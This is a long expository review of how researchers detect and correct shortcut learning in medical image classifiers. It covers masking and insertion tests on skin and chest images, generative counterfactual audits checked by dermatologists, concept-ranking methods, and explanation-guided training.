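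They then built a "trap set" by exaggerating the correlations between the artefacts and the diagnosis in the training images and reversing them in the test images, so a network that relied on the artefacts would do badly. The debiasing method they tried adds small classifiers that detect each artefact from the network's internal features, then adjusts the features until those classifiers fail. For one network, it raised the AUC from 0.447 to 0.514 on the trap set, which is still about chance, and from 0.722 to 0.760 on the Atlas. Averaging out the background worked better on the trap set (0.624) but slightly worse than no debiasing on the Atlas (0.705). It also leaves hairs, bubbles and rulers in place where they lie across the lesion.

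### Chest X-rays without lungs

In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) tested networks with and without retraining on the altered images. They made five versions of each of 93,203 chest X-rays: the complete image, the image without the lungs, the image without a box containing the lungs, only the lungs, and only the box. They trained networks on each version to detect five conditions and tested every network on all five versions.

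Networks trained and tested without the box had an AUC of at least 0.74, with the lowest for pneumonia. Some of this performance could come from the patient's age or sex, which may affect the rest of the image. As a control, the researchers fitted a simple model to birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam. It reached 0.60 for pneumonia, so the masked X-rays contained predictive information beyond those three variables.

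More surprisingly, in the test without retraining, the networks trained on complete X-rays did better on images without lungs than on images with only the lungs, for all five conditions. This is weaker evidence of shortcuts than it seems, because the lungs' exact outline leaves out the heart, which doctors need to see to diagnose an enlarged heart, and can leave out the fluid of a pleural effusion. Performance rose considerably when the whole box was visible.

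A radiology resident with five years of experience also read some of the images and found two of the 35 cases of disease in X-rays without lungs or without the box. One of the two was an enlarged heart that was still visible. The networks were using information that the resident could not recognise.

Sourget and colleagues also used the method on 1,345 photographs of the retina, to detect glaucoma. Specialists diagnose this disease partly from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and from the paler cup inside it. Here, removing parts of the images did not suggest a shortcut. The AUC was 0.68 with complete images and 0.78 with only the disc, but 0.58 without the disc and 0.44 without the whole box containing it.

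The researchers then enlarged the cut-outs slightly in one class only, either the healthy eyes or the eyes with glaucoma. With even the smallest enlargement, the network trained on discs alone reached an AUC of 1.0. This network was evidently very sensitive to disc size, which by itself is not a sign of glaucoma. The relevant sign is the size of the cup relative to the disc. A heatmap centred on the disc would match the specialists' reference whether the network used the cup-to-disc ratio or only the disc size.

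A network can also use the right organ and a shortcut together. Sourget and colleagues mapped a network's predictions of an enlarged heart using SHAP, which covers many combinations of image patches to estimate how much each patch contributes. The map highlighted both the heart and the device in a patient with a pacemaker, and the heart in a patient without one. A cardiologist who saw only the second map would have good reason to approve it, even though the same network might raise its score for the next patient because of a pacemaker. SHAP maps are also attribution maps, so they could be wrong. Erasing the pacemaker while leaving the heart unchanged, or adding one to another patient's X-ray, would be a firmer test.

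### A worked insertion test

Suppose an evaluator suspects that a melanoma classifier relies on rulers in the photographs. The evaluator takes six photographs without a ruler and makes two edited copies of each, one with a ruler beside the lesion and one with a blank strip of the same size in the same place. The blank strip measures the effect of pasting anything there. The classifier flags a lesion when its score is at least 0.50. The numbers in this example are invented.

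| Lesion | Original | Blank strip | Ruler | Change with ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mole 1 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.30 | +0.20 |
| Mole 2 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.55 | +0.30 |
| Mole 3 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.70 | +0.35 |
| Mole 4 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.72 | +0.27 |
| Melanoma 1 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.66 | +0.26 |
| Melanoma 2 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.92 | +0.12 |

The mean change compares each photograph with its own edited copy, so differences between patients cancel out:

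$$\text{mean change}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[p(\text{image}_i\text{ with ruler})-p(\text{image}_i)\big]=\frac{1.50}{6}=0.25$$

For the blank strip the mean change is 0.18/6 = 0.03, which leaves 0.22 for the ruler itself.

The other useful measure is the number of flipped diagnoses. The ruler flips four of the six: moles 2, 3 and 4 and melanoma 1. The strip also flips mole 4, so only three of the flips require a ruler. Flips are what matter to patients, but they depend on how close the score already was to the threshold. Mole 1's score rises by 0.20 without flipping the diagnosis, while a rise of 0.07 is enough to flip mole 4.

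Melanoma 1 shows why results for melanomas and harmless moles should be reported separately. Adding the ruler makes the classifier flag this melanoma, which it had missed, so sensitivity (the share of melanomas flagged) rises from one in two to two in two. But specificity (the share of harmless moles left unflagged) falls from four in four to one in four. An evaluator who tested only melanomas would conclude that rulers improve the classifier.

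### Pen marks and coloured patches

A German trial in 2018 used real ink, so no editing software could have affected the result. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas with and without marks from a violet surgical pen. They also cropped the photographs to cut the marks out. The classifier had trained on more than 120,000 images and had approval as a medical device in Europe. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

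| Photographs | Melanomas detected (of 23) | Moles wrongly flagged (of 107) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| Marked | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

Ink on the skin more than tripled the false alarms. The AUC barely changed, because a mark that raises the scores of melanomas and moles alike can leave most of their ranking intact. But a clinic uses a fixed threshold, so higher scores push more harmless moles over it.

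The cropped photographs gave fewer false alarms than the unmarked ones, which had no ink either. Cropping must therefore have done something besides removing ink, such as removing other distractions or enlarging the lesion. Cropping the unmarked photographs as well would control for these effects. Winkler and colleagues suspect that ink was more common beside melanomas in the training images, but the experiment shows only that the classifier relies on ink, not how it came to do so.

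Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, counted coloured calibration patches in 46% of 19,298 benign ISIC images and in none of 2,506 malignant ones. They trained a standard network on these biased data, then tested it by removing and inserting patches. To remove a patch, they used inpainting, in which software fills a hole with plausible skin. To insert one, they copied a patch from a benign image into a malignant image, and discarded the results in which it overlapped the lesion.

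Removing the patches from benign images raised the malignancy score by 0.27 on average and pushed 21.1% of the images over the threshold of 0.4. Inserting patches into 361 malignant images had a much larger effect, changing the scores by 0.46 on average and reducing sensitivity from 0.886 to 0.191, a drop of 69.5 percentage points. The paper describes this 69.5% as a share of the cancers that the network had originally detected, but it is a share of all 361 images. The network now missed about 78% of the cancers it had detected.

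Removing and inserting patches had different effects partly because the scores started at different levels. Benign images with patches had scores near zero, so even a large rise often left them below 0.4. Nauta and colleagues also think the patches may appear beside moles that are easier to recognise as harmless, in which case the network would rely less on the patch.

They ran two controls. Inpainting random areas of images without patches changed the scores little, so the software was not the main cause. Inpainting exactly the area that an inserted patch would cover did not reproduce the large drops, so the drops did not happen simply because the patches hid something important.

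The researchers also retrained the network after inpainting every patch in the training set, so it could not have learned that patches mean "benign". Removing patches from benign test images then flipped only 0.6% of diagnoses, but inserting them into malignant images still flipped 33.5%. The retrained network probably responded erratically to patches because its training images contained none. A high flip rate after insertion therefore does not prove that a network learned a shortcut. The difference between the original network's 69.5% flip rate after insertion and the retrained network's 33.5% is a more cautious estimate of what the biased training data contributed.

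### Controls in newer tests

Much of the recent work tests vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in words. In *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hid the lesion in 200 skin photographs and asked MedGemma-4B, a medical vision-language model, for a diagnosis. The model declined in only 12% of cases and otherwise defaulted to basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. When the prompt told it to describe the visible features first, it declined in 72%.

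A model may still give an answer when the lesion is masked, even if it can't classify the image correctly. For example, a model that replies "basal cell carcinoma" to every masked photograph has an AUC of 0.5, like the networks trained on black pictures. That reply is a default produced by the language part of the model and need not involve any cue in the background. An evaluator should therefore check whether the answers on masked images still vary with the true diagnosis.

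The position of a control mask can also change the conclusion. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports that masking the region a radiologist had marked for a finding changed 17% to 28% of the answers from models that use the image. A mask of the same size changed 3% to 10% of answers when placed in the farthest corner, but 10% to 15% when placed at an anatomically comparable position. The corner of an X-ray is mostly empty, so comparing against a corner mask makes the models seem to depend more specifically on the marked region than they do.

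Gurram (2026), in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, has the most thorough set of controls. The study covers several kinds of medical image, including colonoscopy, X-ray and ultrasound, but not dermatology. For each image, software erases the finding by inpainting. A control copy has an edit of the same shape, made with the same tool, elsewhere in the image. Another has an edited ring just outside the finding, which tests whether a model responds to editing at that spot. The main measure is a difference between two rates:

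$$\text{sensitivity gap}=P(\text{denies or refers}\mid\text{finding erased})-P(\text{denies or refers}\mid\text{control edit})$$

Here "refers" means the model passes the case to a doctor. A model that always answers "absent" scores zero, because it denies the finding equally often in both copies. Nine current general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, had gaps between 0.27 and 0.47. They still reported 41% to 62% of the erased findings.

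Those last figures probably overstate the fault. Two trainee physicians, who did not know which images had been edited, also reported a finding in 54.7% of their readings of erased images. Software can erase a tumour but leave its effects on the surrounding tissue. The evidence is stronger for colonoscopy, where the physicians' readings suggested that the erasures had worked, yet the models still reported 45% of the erased polyps.

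Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, annotated hair, dark corners, ink and rulers in the ISIC 2019 skin-lesion images, which gives evaluators marked regions to remove. *ICON decomposition* (2026) uses the same collection to create shortcuts of known strength by inserting an artificial timestamp or lens artefact into a chosen share of one class's training images. Evaluators can use networks trained on these images to check whether a test gives a stronger result as the shortcut gets stronger.

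Inserted artefacts should also look real. Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues (2023) blurred the edge of their artificial dark corners because the earlier version was a hard-edged black mask. They also assembled a test set of 4,124 images, half of them showing melanomas, that all have real dark corners.

When a shortcut lies in the area around the lesion, the evaluator can keep the lesion and replace everything else. Attia and Mukherjee placed each of 150 lesions on six synthetic skin tones and counted how often the melanoma decision changed. This tests a finished classifier with the lesion fully visible, which the experiments with black boxes could not do.

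All of these tests require someone to identify a suspected shortcut first. Nauta and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only for a bias that people can identify and cut out of the image. A particular scanner's noise pattern has no outline to cut along, and an evaluator who has never thought of it will not test for it.

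## Searching for features that are not on the checklist

An evaluator can search for unsuspected features by having software alter a photograph until the classifier's diagnosis changes, then asking dermatologists what is different. The altered photograph, called a counterfactual image, can show a change in tint or texture, which a heatmap cannot. The pen-mark and patch experiments instead tested features that were already suspected, and attribution maps did badly at revealing planted signals that users did not know about.

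### Five classifiers and 960 pairs of images

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues described a search of this kind in *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). Their preprint, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, and DeGrave's 2024 thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, give the details.

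They examined five classifiers. DeepDerm is a reconstruction of a famous academic classifier from its original training data. ModelDerm 2018 is an academic classifier, and a later version is approved in Europe. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection are smartphone apps. The fifth is a smaller imitation of the winner of a 2020 melanoma competition. Other developers declined to share their models.

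For each classifier, the researchers trained a generator, a network that takes a photograph and a target score and redraws the photograph to match that score. Training pushes the generator towards three goals. The classifier should give the new image roughly the target score. A second network, the discriminator, should be unable to distinguish the new image from a real photograph. The generator should also be able to turn the new image back into something close to the original, which keeps the new image recognisable as the same lesion. The trained generator then produces a "benign" and a "malignant" version of each photograph.

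In an earlier form of this technique, the discriminator compared each new image with real photographs that had received a similar score. If high-scoring photographs often contained rulers, the generator could learn to add rulers even if they did not affect the classifier's score. DeGrave and colleagues removed this incentive by making the discriminator compare new images with real photographs of every score. A difference between the two versions of an image should therefore affect the classifier.

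The researchers trained ten generators because each of the five classifiers needed one for dermoscopic images and one for ordinary clinical photographs. Training each generator took between a week and a month on one graphics card. The researchers kept a pair of generated images only if the two versions fell on opposite sides of the classifier's threshold and neither of two dermatologists saw faults in the images. They used only photographs that produced a usable pair for all five classifiers. The final set had 92 clinical and 100 dermoscopic photographs, giving 960 pairs.

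Two dermatologists reviewed the pairs independently, without knowing which classifier a pair belonged to or which version the classifier had scored as malignant. For each pair, they chose the version that looked more like a melanoma and described the differences in their own words. After each had done 100 pairs, the team grouped the descriptions into a menu, but the dermatologists could still type in anything new. A form with only the ABCD signs would have given them nowhere to record hair or a pink tint. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so the whole set would take one person about 24 hours.

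### What the dermatologists saw

| Feature | Version in which it was usually stronger |
|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually malignant |
| Atypical pigment network | Malignant, for DeepDerm and both apps on dermoscopic images |
| Darker surrounding skin | Malignant, on clinical photographs |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually benign on dermoscopic images, sometimes malignant on clinical ones |
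| Net-like texture of the surrounding skin | Benign, for Scanoma and ModelDerm |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Depends on the classifier |
| Pink tint | Depends on the classifier |

The classifiers therefore relied on checklist signs and on several features that are not on any checklist. Darker pigment was the most frequent difference for every classifier, appearing in most pairs. But frequency is a poor measure of reliance, because it also depends on how many photographs have the feature and how easily a person notices it.

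Uneven borders were a leading difference only for ModelDerm on clinical photographs, but the other classifiers may still have used the border. DeGrave notes that generators of this type have trouble making large changes of shape, so they may rarely alter a lesion's outline or size. The method is therefore probably weakest on asymmetry and border, the first two criteria in the rule.

The source of the unexpected features is also unclear. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Roxana Daneshjou, a senior member of the team, suggests that a training set might have contained many melanomas on hairy skin. That would explain a classifier raising its score for hair. On dermoscopic images, however, hair usually lowered the score, which would require the opposite pattern in the data.

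Some of the classifiers' errors were ones a doctor could reasonably have made. Scanoma wrongly flagged a benign lesion partly because of its dark pigment and atypical network, and the dermatologists on the team said they would have ordered a biopsy too. It flagged another benign lesion partly because the surrounding skin had little visible texture, which is not a reason a dermatologist would give.

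### The colour test

A generator can change several features at once, so DeGrave and colleagues also changed one by itself. They chose colour because a formula can shift it precisely, whereas they had no reliable way to add or remove a pigment network without changing anything else. They shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images in their collection and reran every classifier.

DeepDerm gave pinker images lower malignancy scores and Scanoma gave them higher ones, as expected from the pairs. The largest average change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's score. With a threshold of 0.50, a fall of that size would move a lesion from 0.60 (malignant) to 0.43 (not malignant). Digital cameras make similar adjustments when they correct for the colour of the light, so the same mole could get a different diagnosis if it were photographed with a different phone.

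The shift changed the lesion's colour along with the skin's, so the test confirms that the classifier relies on overall tint, but not that it relies on the colour of the surrounding skin. The researchers ran no such test for hair, skin texture or brown spots. They tried changing brightness, but the results depended on how they did it, so they could not tell whether the darker skin in the "malignant" versions represented the patient's skin tone or the lighting. Either would be a concern. Cameras often expose dark skin poorly, so a classifier that depends on lighting could also work less well for patients with darker skin.

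### Agreement with dermatologists and accuracy

Agreement with experts can also be measured by how often a classifier and the dermatologists chose the same version as more suspicious. Scanoma's choices matched the dermatologists' most often on both kinds of image, although other classifiers were better at telling melanomas from lookalikes. The competition classifier was the most accurate on clinical photographs, even though it had not been trained on any. ModelDerm had never been trained on dermoscopic images, and its choices on them matched the dermatologists' less often than chance would predict.

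Someone choosing the classifier that agreed most with dermatologists would have picked Scanoma and ended up with lower accuracy. Five classifiers are too few to show how agreement and accuracy relate in general, but this one case is enough to show that agreement cannot be used as a substitute for accuracy. None of the five did well on a third collection of 282 photographs, which had biopsy-confirmed diagnoses, included varied skin tones, and could not have been in the classifiers' training data.

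### What a person cannot name

Dermatologists can report only differences they notice and have words for. Classifiers can predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which ophthalmologists find very hard, so experts evidently miss some useful patterns. Rare features may also go unreported, because a feature that appears in one photograph in 200 could easily be absent from all 192 in the study.

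A wider panel might help name the visual cues. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024) describes a similar framework at Google in which experts from several disciplines interpret them. Image generators have also improved. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging* uses diffusion models, which build an image by gradually removing noise, to add signs of disease to a healthy eye while preserving its blood vessels and optic disc. Experts found the results realistic. But a realistic image can still contain changes that don't affect the classifier's output, so an evaluator has to test any suspicious change separately.

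### Ranking 20,000 words

Visual concept ranking calculates which words from a long list matter to a model's answers. Janizek, Xu and colleagues designed it in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) for models that take images and text and answer in words. Their list contains the 20,000 most common English words plus medical terms.

A separate model, trained to match pictures with captions, first scores how well each word fits each photograph. The method then records the tested model's internal activity for each photograph, as a list of thousands of numbers, and fits a linear formula that predicts a word's score from that activity. The formula's weights, scaled to a total length of one, give a direction $v_k$ in which the activity moves as concept $k$ becomes stronger. The last step measures how fast the log-probability $S$ of the answer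 "malignant" rises in that direction, averaged over $N$ photographs with activities $a_i$:

$$\psi_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla S(a_i)\cdot v_k$$

A positive value means the concept pushes the model towards "malignant". With so many words, some will look important by chance. The researchers therefore repeat the calculation on resampled photographs and divide the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of words, which gives 0.0000025 for 20,000 words.

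They use gradients because correlations can suggest that a model uses a feature it ignores. For example, a model might diagnose pneumonia from cloudy areas in the lungs, while the hospital auditing it puts a marker on most pneumonia scans. The marker would then correlate with the model's answers, although removing it would not change those answers.

To test this, Janizek and colleagues trained models on simple shapes in which one feature, such as a colour, counted against the positive answer. They then audited the models on images in which that feature accompanied the positive answer. Visual concept ranking identified the direction of the feature's effect correctly in 92% of 60 runs, compared with 18% for a method based on correlations. In other tests with shapes, visual concept ranking could not detect reliance on an object's position (left or right, top or bottom), which is the one thing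 heatmaps show well.

### Purple ink under a medical name

Janizek and colleagues then examined OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on clinical skin photographs. Giving it a few solved examples in the prompt improved its accuracy for patients with darker skin and reduced it for patients with lighter skin. The researchers ranked concepts separately for the two groups, with and without the examples.

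The concept "tattoo" or "purpura/petechiae" raised the probability of "malignant" in every condition except lighter skin with examples. Purpura and petechiae are spots of bleeding in the skin, so an evaluator who read only that label might have thought the model was using a medical sign. The photographs that matched the concepts most strongly showed blue and purple ink, which dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy.

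The researchers checked this by drawing purple dots on computer-generated pictures of plain skin. As the ranking had predicted, the dots raised the malignancy score for darker skin whether or not the prompt included the examples, but raised it for lighter skin only when the prompt left them out. A model's reliance on a shortcut can change with the prompt, so the result of a test with one prompt may not hold for another. The experiment does not show that ink caused the changes in accuracy.

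Labels were misleading in a larger model too. In OpenFlamingo-4B, concepts labelled "collar", "neck" and "teeth" lowered the malignancy score, and the matching photographs showed faces and necks. The concept labelled "hair" mostly matched scalps. On generated pictures, the model did give lower scores to lesions on faces and scalps than to lesions on plain skin. In a chest X-ray test, the images matching "wiring" showed pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. An evaluator should look at the matching images before interpreting any word on the list, and then alter the feature to confirm the interpretation.

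The method needs a model's gradients, so outsiders cannot apply it to commercial models they can reach only through an interface. The word list also limits the method, though much less than a checklist would.

### Concepts that only accompany the diagnosis

Once a search has produced candidate concepts, an evaluator can label photographs for them and estimate how much each one contributes. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple formula for predicting a concept from the network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the evaluator concludes that the network has encoded the concept. *ICON decomposition* argues that this confuses concepts the network relies on with concepts that happen to accompany the diagnosis in the audit photographs.

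In an invented example, rulers and melanoma have a correlation of 0.6 in the audit photographs, and a network's score has a correlation of 0.8 with melanoma but does not depend on rulers. The score will still have a correlation of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 with rulers, so a ruler on its own seems to explain 0.48², or 23%, of the variation in the score. ICON considers the concepts and the diagnosis together and starts with the strongest. The diagnosis comes first and explains 0.8², or 64%, of the variation. The ruler then adds nothing, and 36% remains unexplained.

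For an inner layer with thousands of numbers, ICON first looks for combinations of concepts that vary together with combinations of the layer's activity. It then divides the variation in each combination among the original concepts in the same way. The shares and the unexplained remainder always add up to 100%, so layers can be compared.

In one skin-cancer test, the researchers trained a network on photographs without the inserted lens artefact, then audited it on photographs in which the artefact's correlation with melanoma rose as high as 0.94. ICON gave the artefact less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers, while the probe gave it up to 12%. In another test, they trained several networks, varying the share of melanomas with the artefact from 0% to 90%, and ICON's figure for the final layer rose from about zero to 43%. Both kinds of network detected the lens in their early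 layers, because it is visible in the picture, but only those that had learned the shortcut used it in their predictions.

ICON's rule for shared variation can also hide a shortcut. Suppose the score correlates at 0.70 with melanoma and 0.65 with rulers, and melanoma and rulers still correlate at 0.6 with each other. ICON gives melanoma 49% and the ruler only 8%, although an ordinary regression would give them fairly similar weights of 0.48 and 0.36. A low share is therefore most reassuring when the suspected feature appears about equally often in the audit photographs of melanomas and of moles. In the simulations, ICON clearly beat the alternatives on inner layers, but one standard regression measure did slightly better on the final score.

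Researchers can test a result by retraining the network, as they did with one that identified binge drinkers from MRI brain scans. Its accuracy was 60.0%, where guessing would give 50%. In the ICON analysis, the person's sex was the main explanation for the network's final layer, and binge drinking explained almost nothing more. When the researchers retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, its accuracy fell to 53.3%, so most of its apparent ability to detect drinking had come from telling men from women.

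ICON cannot identify a concept that is missing from its list. A large unexplained share may mean that a concept is missing, or that the network encodes a listed concept in a way that a linear method does not capture.

### Sun damage that students could learn to see

A feature outside the checklist may be a shortcut, or it may be a diagnostic sign missing from the checklist. Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) give an example of the second in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*. They trained a network to distinguish seven kinds of pigmented lesion. Its Grad-CAM maps highlighted the background more for actinic keratosis, a rough patch that can develop into cancer, than for the other diagnoses.

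The surrounding skin is a useful clue here, although a map like that usually suggests a shortcut. Long exposure to ultraviolet light causes actinic keratoses and also damages the skin around them. Tschandl and colleagues suspected that people concentrate on the lesion and miss this clue. They had 189 medical students diagnose 25 images, told them to look for sun damage around the lesion, and tested them again. Correct diagnoses rose from 32.5% to 47.3% for actinic keratosis and from 55.2% to 59.1% overall. Since six of the 25 images showed actinic keratosis, that one diagnosis accounts for nearly all of the overall gain.

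The result shows that the clue is useful to people, at least on these images. It does not prove that the network used sun damage, because the maps show only that something in the background mattered. All the students heard about the clue, so practice could also explain part of the gain. Teaching them a shortcut could have improved their scores too. Students who learned that rulers go with melanoma would do better on photographs from a clinic where that is true. The case for sun damage is stronger than the case for rulers because there is a medical reason for sun damage to be there.

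### Three criteria for a new sign

**A medical mechanism** should explain why the disease and the feature occur together, with evidence from outside the dataset. People can invent a reason for almost anything (hair might indicate a part of the body, for instance), so the mechanism should also predict the direction of the effect. Sun damage, for example, should raise the probability of actinic keratosis in any classifier. No such mechanism explains a pink tint that raises one classifier's melanoma score and lowers another's. DeGrave calls the classifiers' dependence on lighting and colour balance almost certainly undesirable, and suspects it arose from differences in how people took or processed the photographs.

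The feature should separate melanomas from harmless moles in a similar way whichever clinic or camera the photographs come from. In these invented figures, each cell gives the share of melanomas with the feature, followed by the share of harmless moles with it.

| Clinic | Brown spots nearby | Pink tint |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% and 20% | 50% and 10% |
| B | 60% and 30% | 20% and 20% |
| C | 30% and 15% | 10% and 30% |

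Brown spots are twice as common with melanoma at every clinic. Pink tint looks like the better sign at clinic A, but it is useless at B and more common without melanoma at C. Comparing the share of images that show a feature within each diagnosis is safer than comparing the classifier's overall accuracy, which can change just because clinics see different conditions. *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2025) addresses that problem for a skin model that moved from telemedicine to other settings. To test for camera effects, the evaluator can photograph the same lesions with several devices, which will change the tint but not remove the brown spots.

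It is not enough for a feature to predict disease consistently across clinics without a mechanism that explains the link. If dermatologists everywhere mark suspicious moles with purple ink, the ink will predict melanoma at every clinic, but it won't help someone photographing a mole at home before any doctor has seen it.

**Performance when the feature is varied.** Removing a feature will usually lower accuracy at the clinic that supplied the training data, whether the feature is a clinical sign or a shortcut, because both predict the diagnosis there. It is more informative to compare performance at a new clinic with the feature intact and with it neutralised, using control edits to account for the effect of editing itself. In that comparison, a fall in AUC from 0.85 to 0.80 when software removes the brown spots means that the spots improved the classifier's performance, while a rise from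 0.78 to 0.82 when software standardises the tint means that the tint had reduced it.

The brown spots in the study by DeGrave and colleagues remain ambiguous by these criteria. They can indicate age or sun exposure, which is a risk factor for melanoma, but no established guideline for diagnosing melanoma includes them. The preprint found no support in the literature for dermatologists using such background features. DeGrave later cited a study that found sun damage more often around melanomas than around benign moles, which strengthens the case for a mechanism. Yet the spots raised the melanoma scores from some classifiers and lowered those from others, so even if sun damage is a real sign of melanoma, some classifiers learned the reverse association.

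A classifier that uses the spots in the right direction could still cause errors if they mainly indicate age. A doctor who already considers the patient's age would count it twice, and a young person with melanoma on undamaged skin would get a lower score. Before accepting the spots as a sign, an evaluator should therefore record the direction of their effect in the particular classifier and check its sensitivity separately in patients with and without sun damage.

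## Training models to highlight what experts mark

When an evaluator finds that a classifier relies on rulers or ink, the developer's simplest repair is to drop the photographs that contain them and retrain, but this can remove much of the dataset. Explanation-guided training keeps the photographs and has experts mark the region that should matter in each one. Developers hope that a network trained to highlight the right region will also use it to classify the image.

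The usual method adds a second term to the loss, the number that training reduces:

$$\text{loss}=\text{prediction loss}+\lambda\times\text{distance}(\text{attribution map},\text{expert mask})$$

The prediction loss is high when the network gives the correct diagnosis a low probability. The distance can be, for example, the share of attribution that falls outside the region the expert marked. The weight λ sets how much this distance counts relative to the prediction loss.

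Suppose a network gives an image of a melanoma a 0.80 probability of being melanoma, and 48% of its attribution lies outside the marked region. The prediction loss is −ln 0.80 = 0.22. With λ = 0.5, the attribution penalty is 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.24, so the total loss is 0.46. With slightly different filters, the network would give the correct diagnosis a probability of only 0.75, but just 10% of its attribution would lie outside the region. The total loss would then be 0.29 + 0.05 = 0.34. Training would therefore move towards the second network, even though it gives the correct diagnosis a lower probability.

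### Right for the right reasons

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) popularized the idea. An annotator marks the pixels that should be irrelevant, and the second term of the loss adds up the squared gradients at those pixels. Ross and colleagues shrank gradients in irrelevant areas because nobody knows in advance how large gradients should be in relevant ones.

They tested this on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the square indicated the digit, and in the test images it was random. An ordinary network got 55% of the test digits right, compared with 96% on digits without squares. Penalising the gradients in the squares raised accuracy to about the level without squares.

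The weight λ is hard to choose. Developers normally pick such settings by accuracy on held-out images, but if those images contain the same shortcut, this method will favour a λ too low to stop the network from using it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the two terms are about equal in size. If λ is much too high, the network fails to learn from the labels and does no better than guessing.

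Their argument for the method is that if an explanation faithfully describes what a model does, constraining the explanation should change what the model does. But gradients describe only the effect of very small changes, so a penalty on them can miss features the model relies on. Suppose a melanoma score rises by 0.40 once a ruler is clearly visible and then stays level. On a photograph with a clear ruler, slightly changing any ruler pixel has no effect, so the gradient there and the penalty are both zero, even though removing the ruler would lower the score by 0.40.

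### Constraining the map or altering the images

Experts' masks can also enter training without any attribution map. The developer can use them to cut the object out of its background, or to hide it, and train on the altered pictures. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, combined both approaches for software that answers questions about pictures. Four of their objectives recur in later work:

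| Objective | What it adds to training | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance | A penalty for attribution outside the mask | The map |
| Alignment | A penalty for any difference in pattern between map and mask | The map |
| Sufficiency | Copies that show only the object, with the correct label | The images |
| Uncertainty | Copies without the object, for which every class should get the same probability | The images |

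The first two need an attribution method, so they inherit its faults. Sufficiency and uncertainty change the network's input. An object-only copy of a mole photograph leaves out any ruler beside the mole, so the network can't use the ruler to classify that copy.

*The Impact of Lesion Focus on the Performance of AI-Based Melanoma Classification* (2026) gives an example of altering the images. The network trained first on lesions cut out and placed on a white background, then on ordinary photographs from the ISIC archive.

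### Coloured patches again

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, applied a map-based penalty to the coloured patches in ISIC's benign images. Their method separates a chosen region's contribution to the network's output from that of everything else, and penalises any contribution from the patch. Software identified the patches as areas whose colour differed from light skin.

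| Training | AUC on images without patches |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 |
| Ordinary, with all patch images dropped | 0.88 |
| Penalty on the patch's contribution | 0.89 |
| Penalty on gradients, as in Ross and colleagues | 0.75 |

The penalty helped a little, but it beat discarding the patch images by only 0.01. (The gradient penalty may have done badly partly because it needed so much memory that Rieger and colleagues could try few settings.) Neither of their test sets can show whether the network had stopped using patches, because one contains no patches and the other has them only beside benign lesions, where relying on them gives the right answer. A better test would be to paste patches into photographs of melanomas, as Nauta and colleagues later did.

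Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, compared six methods on ISIC images, again with the patch images removed from the test set. Ordinary training gave 88.4% accuracy, and none of the six did better. However, a penalty on Grad-CAM attribution reduced the highlighted share of the patch area from 35.2% to 0.9% in Grad-CAM maps. In LIME maps of the same networks, the share fell only from 63.6% to 34.7%. Friedrich and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the explanation method used in training. Someone who checked the networks only with Grad-CAM would have thought that the explanations barely highlighted the patches anymore.

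Penalising the patches also helped the researchers find another possible shortcut, because the maps of one retrained network highlighted the dark corners of a photograph. A network can therefore respond to a penalty on one artefact by relying on a different one.

### Chest X-rays from two hospitals

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) asked whether networks that generalise better after such training also have better saliency maps. They initially assumed so.

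For their first medical task, detecting an enlarged heart, they combined X-rays from two collections. In the 5,542 training images, 90% of the patients with the condition came from one collection and 90% of those without it came from the other. They reversed this in the test images, so a network that relied on recognising the collection would do badly. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the X-ray, where the two collections visibly differed. The second task was detecting pneumonia, with 2,696 training images and radiologists' boxes as masks. The shortcut here was the direction of the X-ray beam, which had a 90% correlation with the diagnosis in training that they again reversed for testing.

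They compared ordinary training with five alternatives:

- **Masked images** had shuffled pixels outside the mask.
- **Matched features** penalised any difference between the network's internal response to a complete image and its response to the masked copy.
- **Adversarial features** pursued the same goal with a second network that tried to tell the two responses apart.
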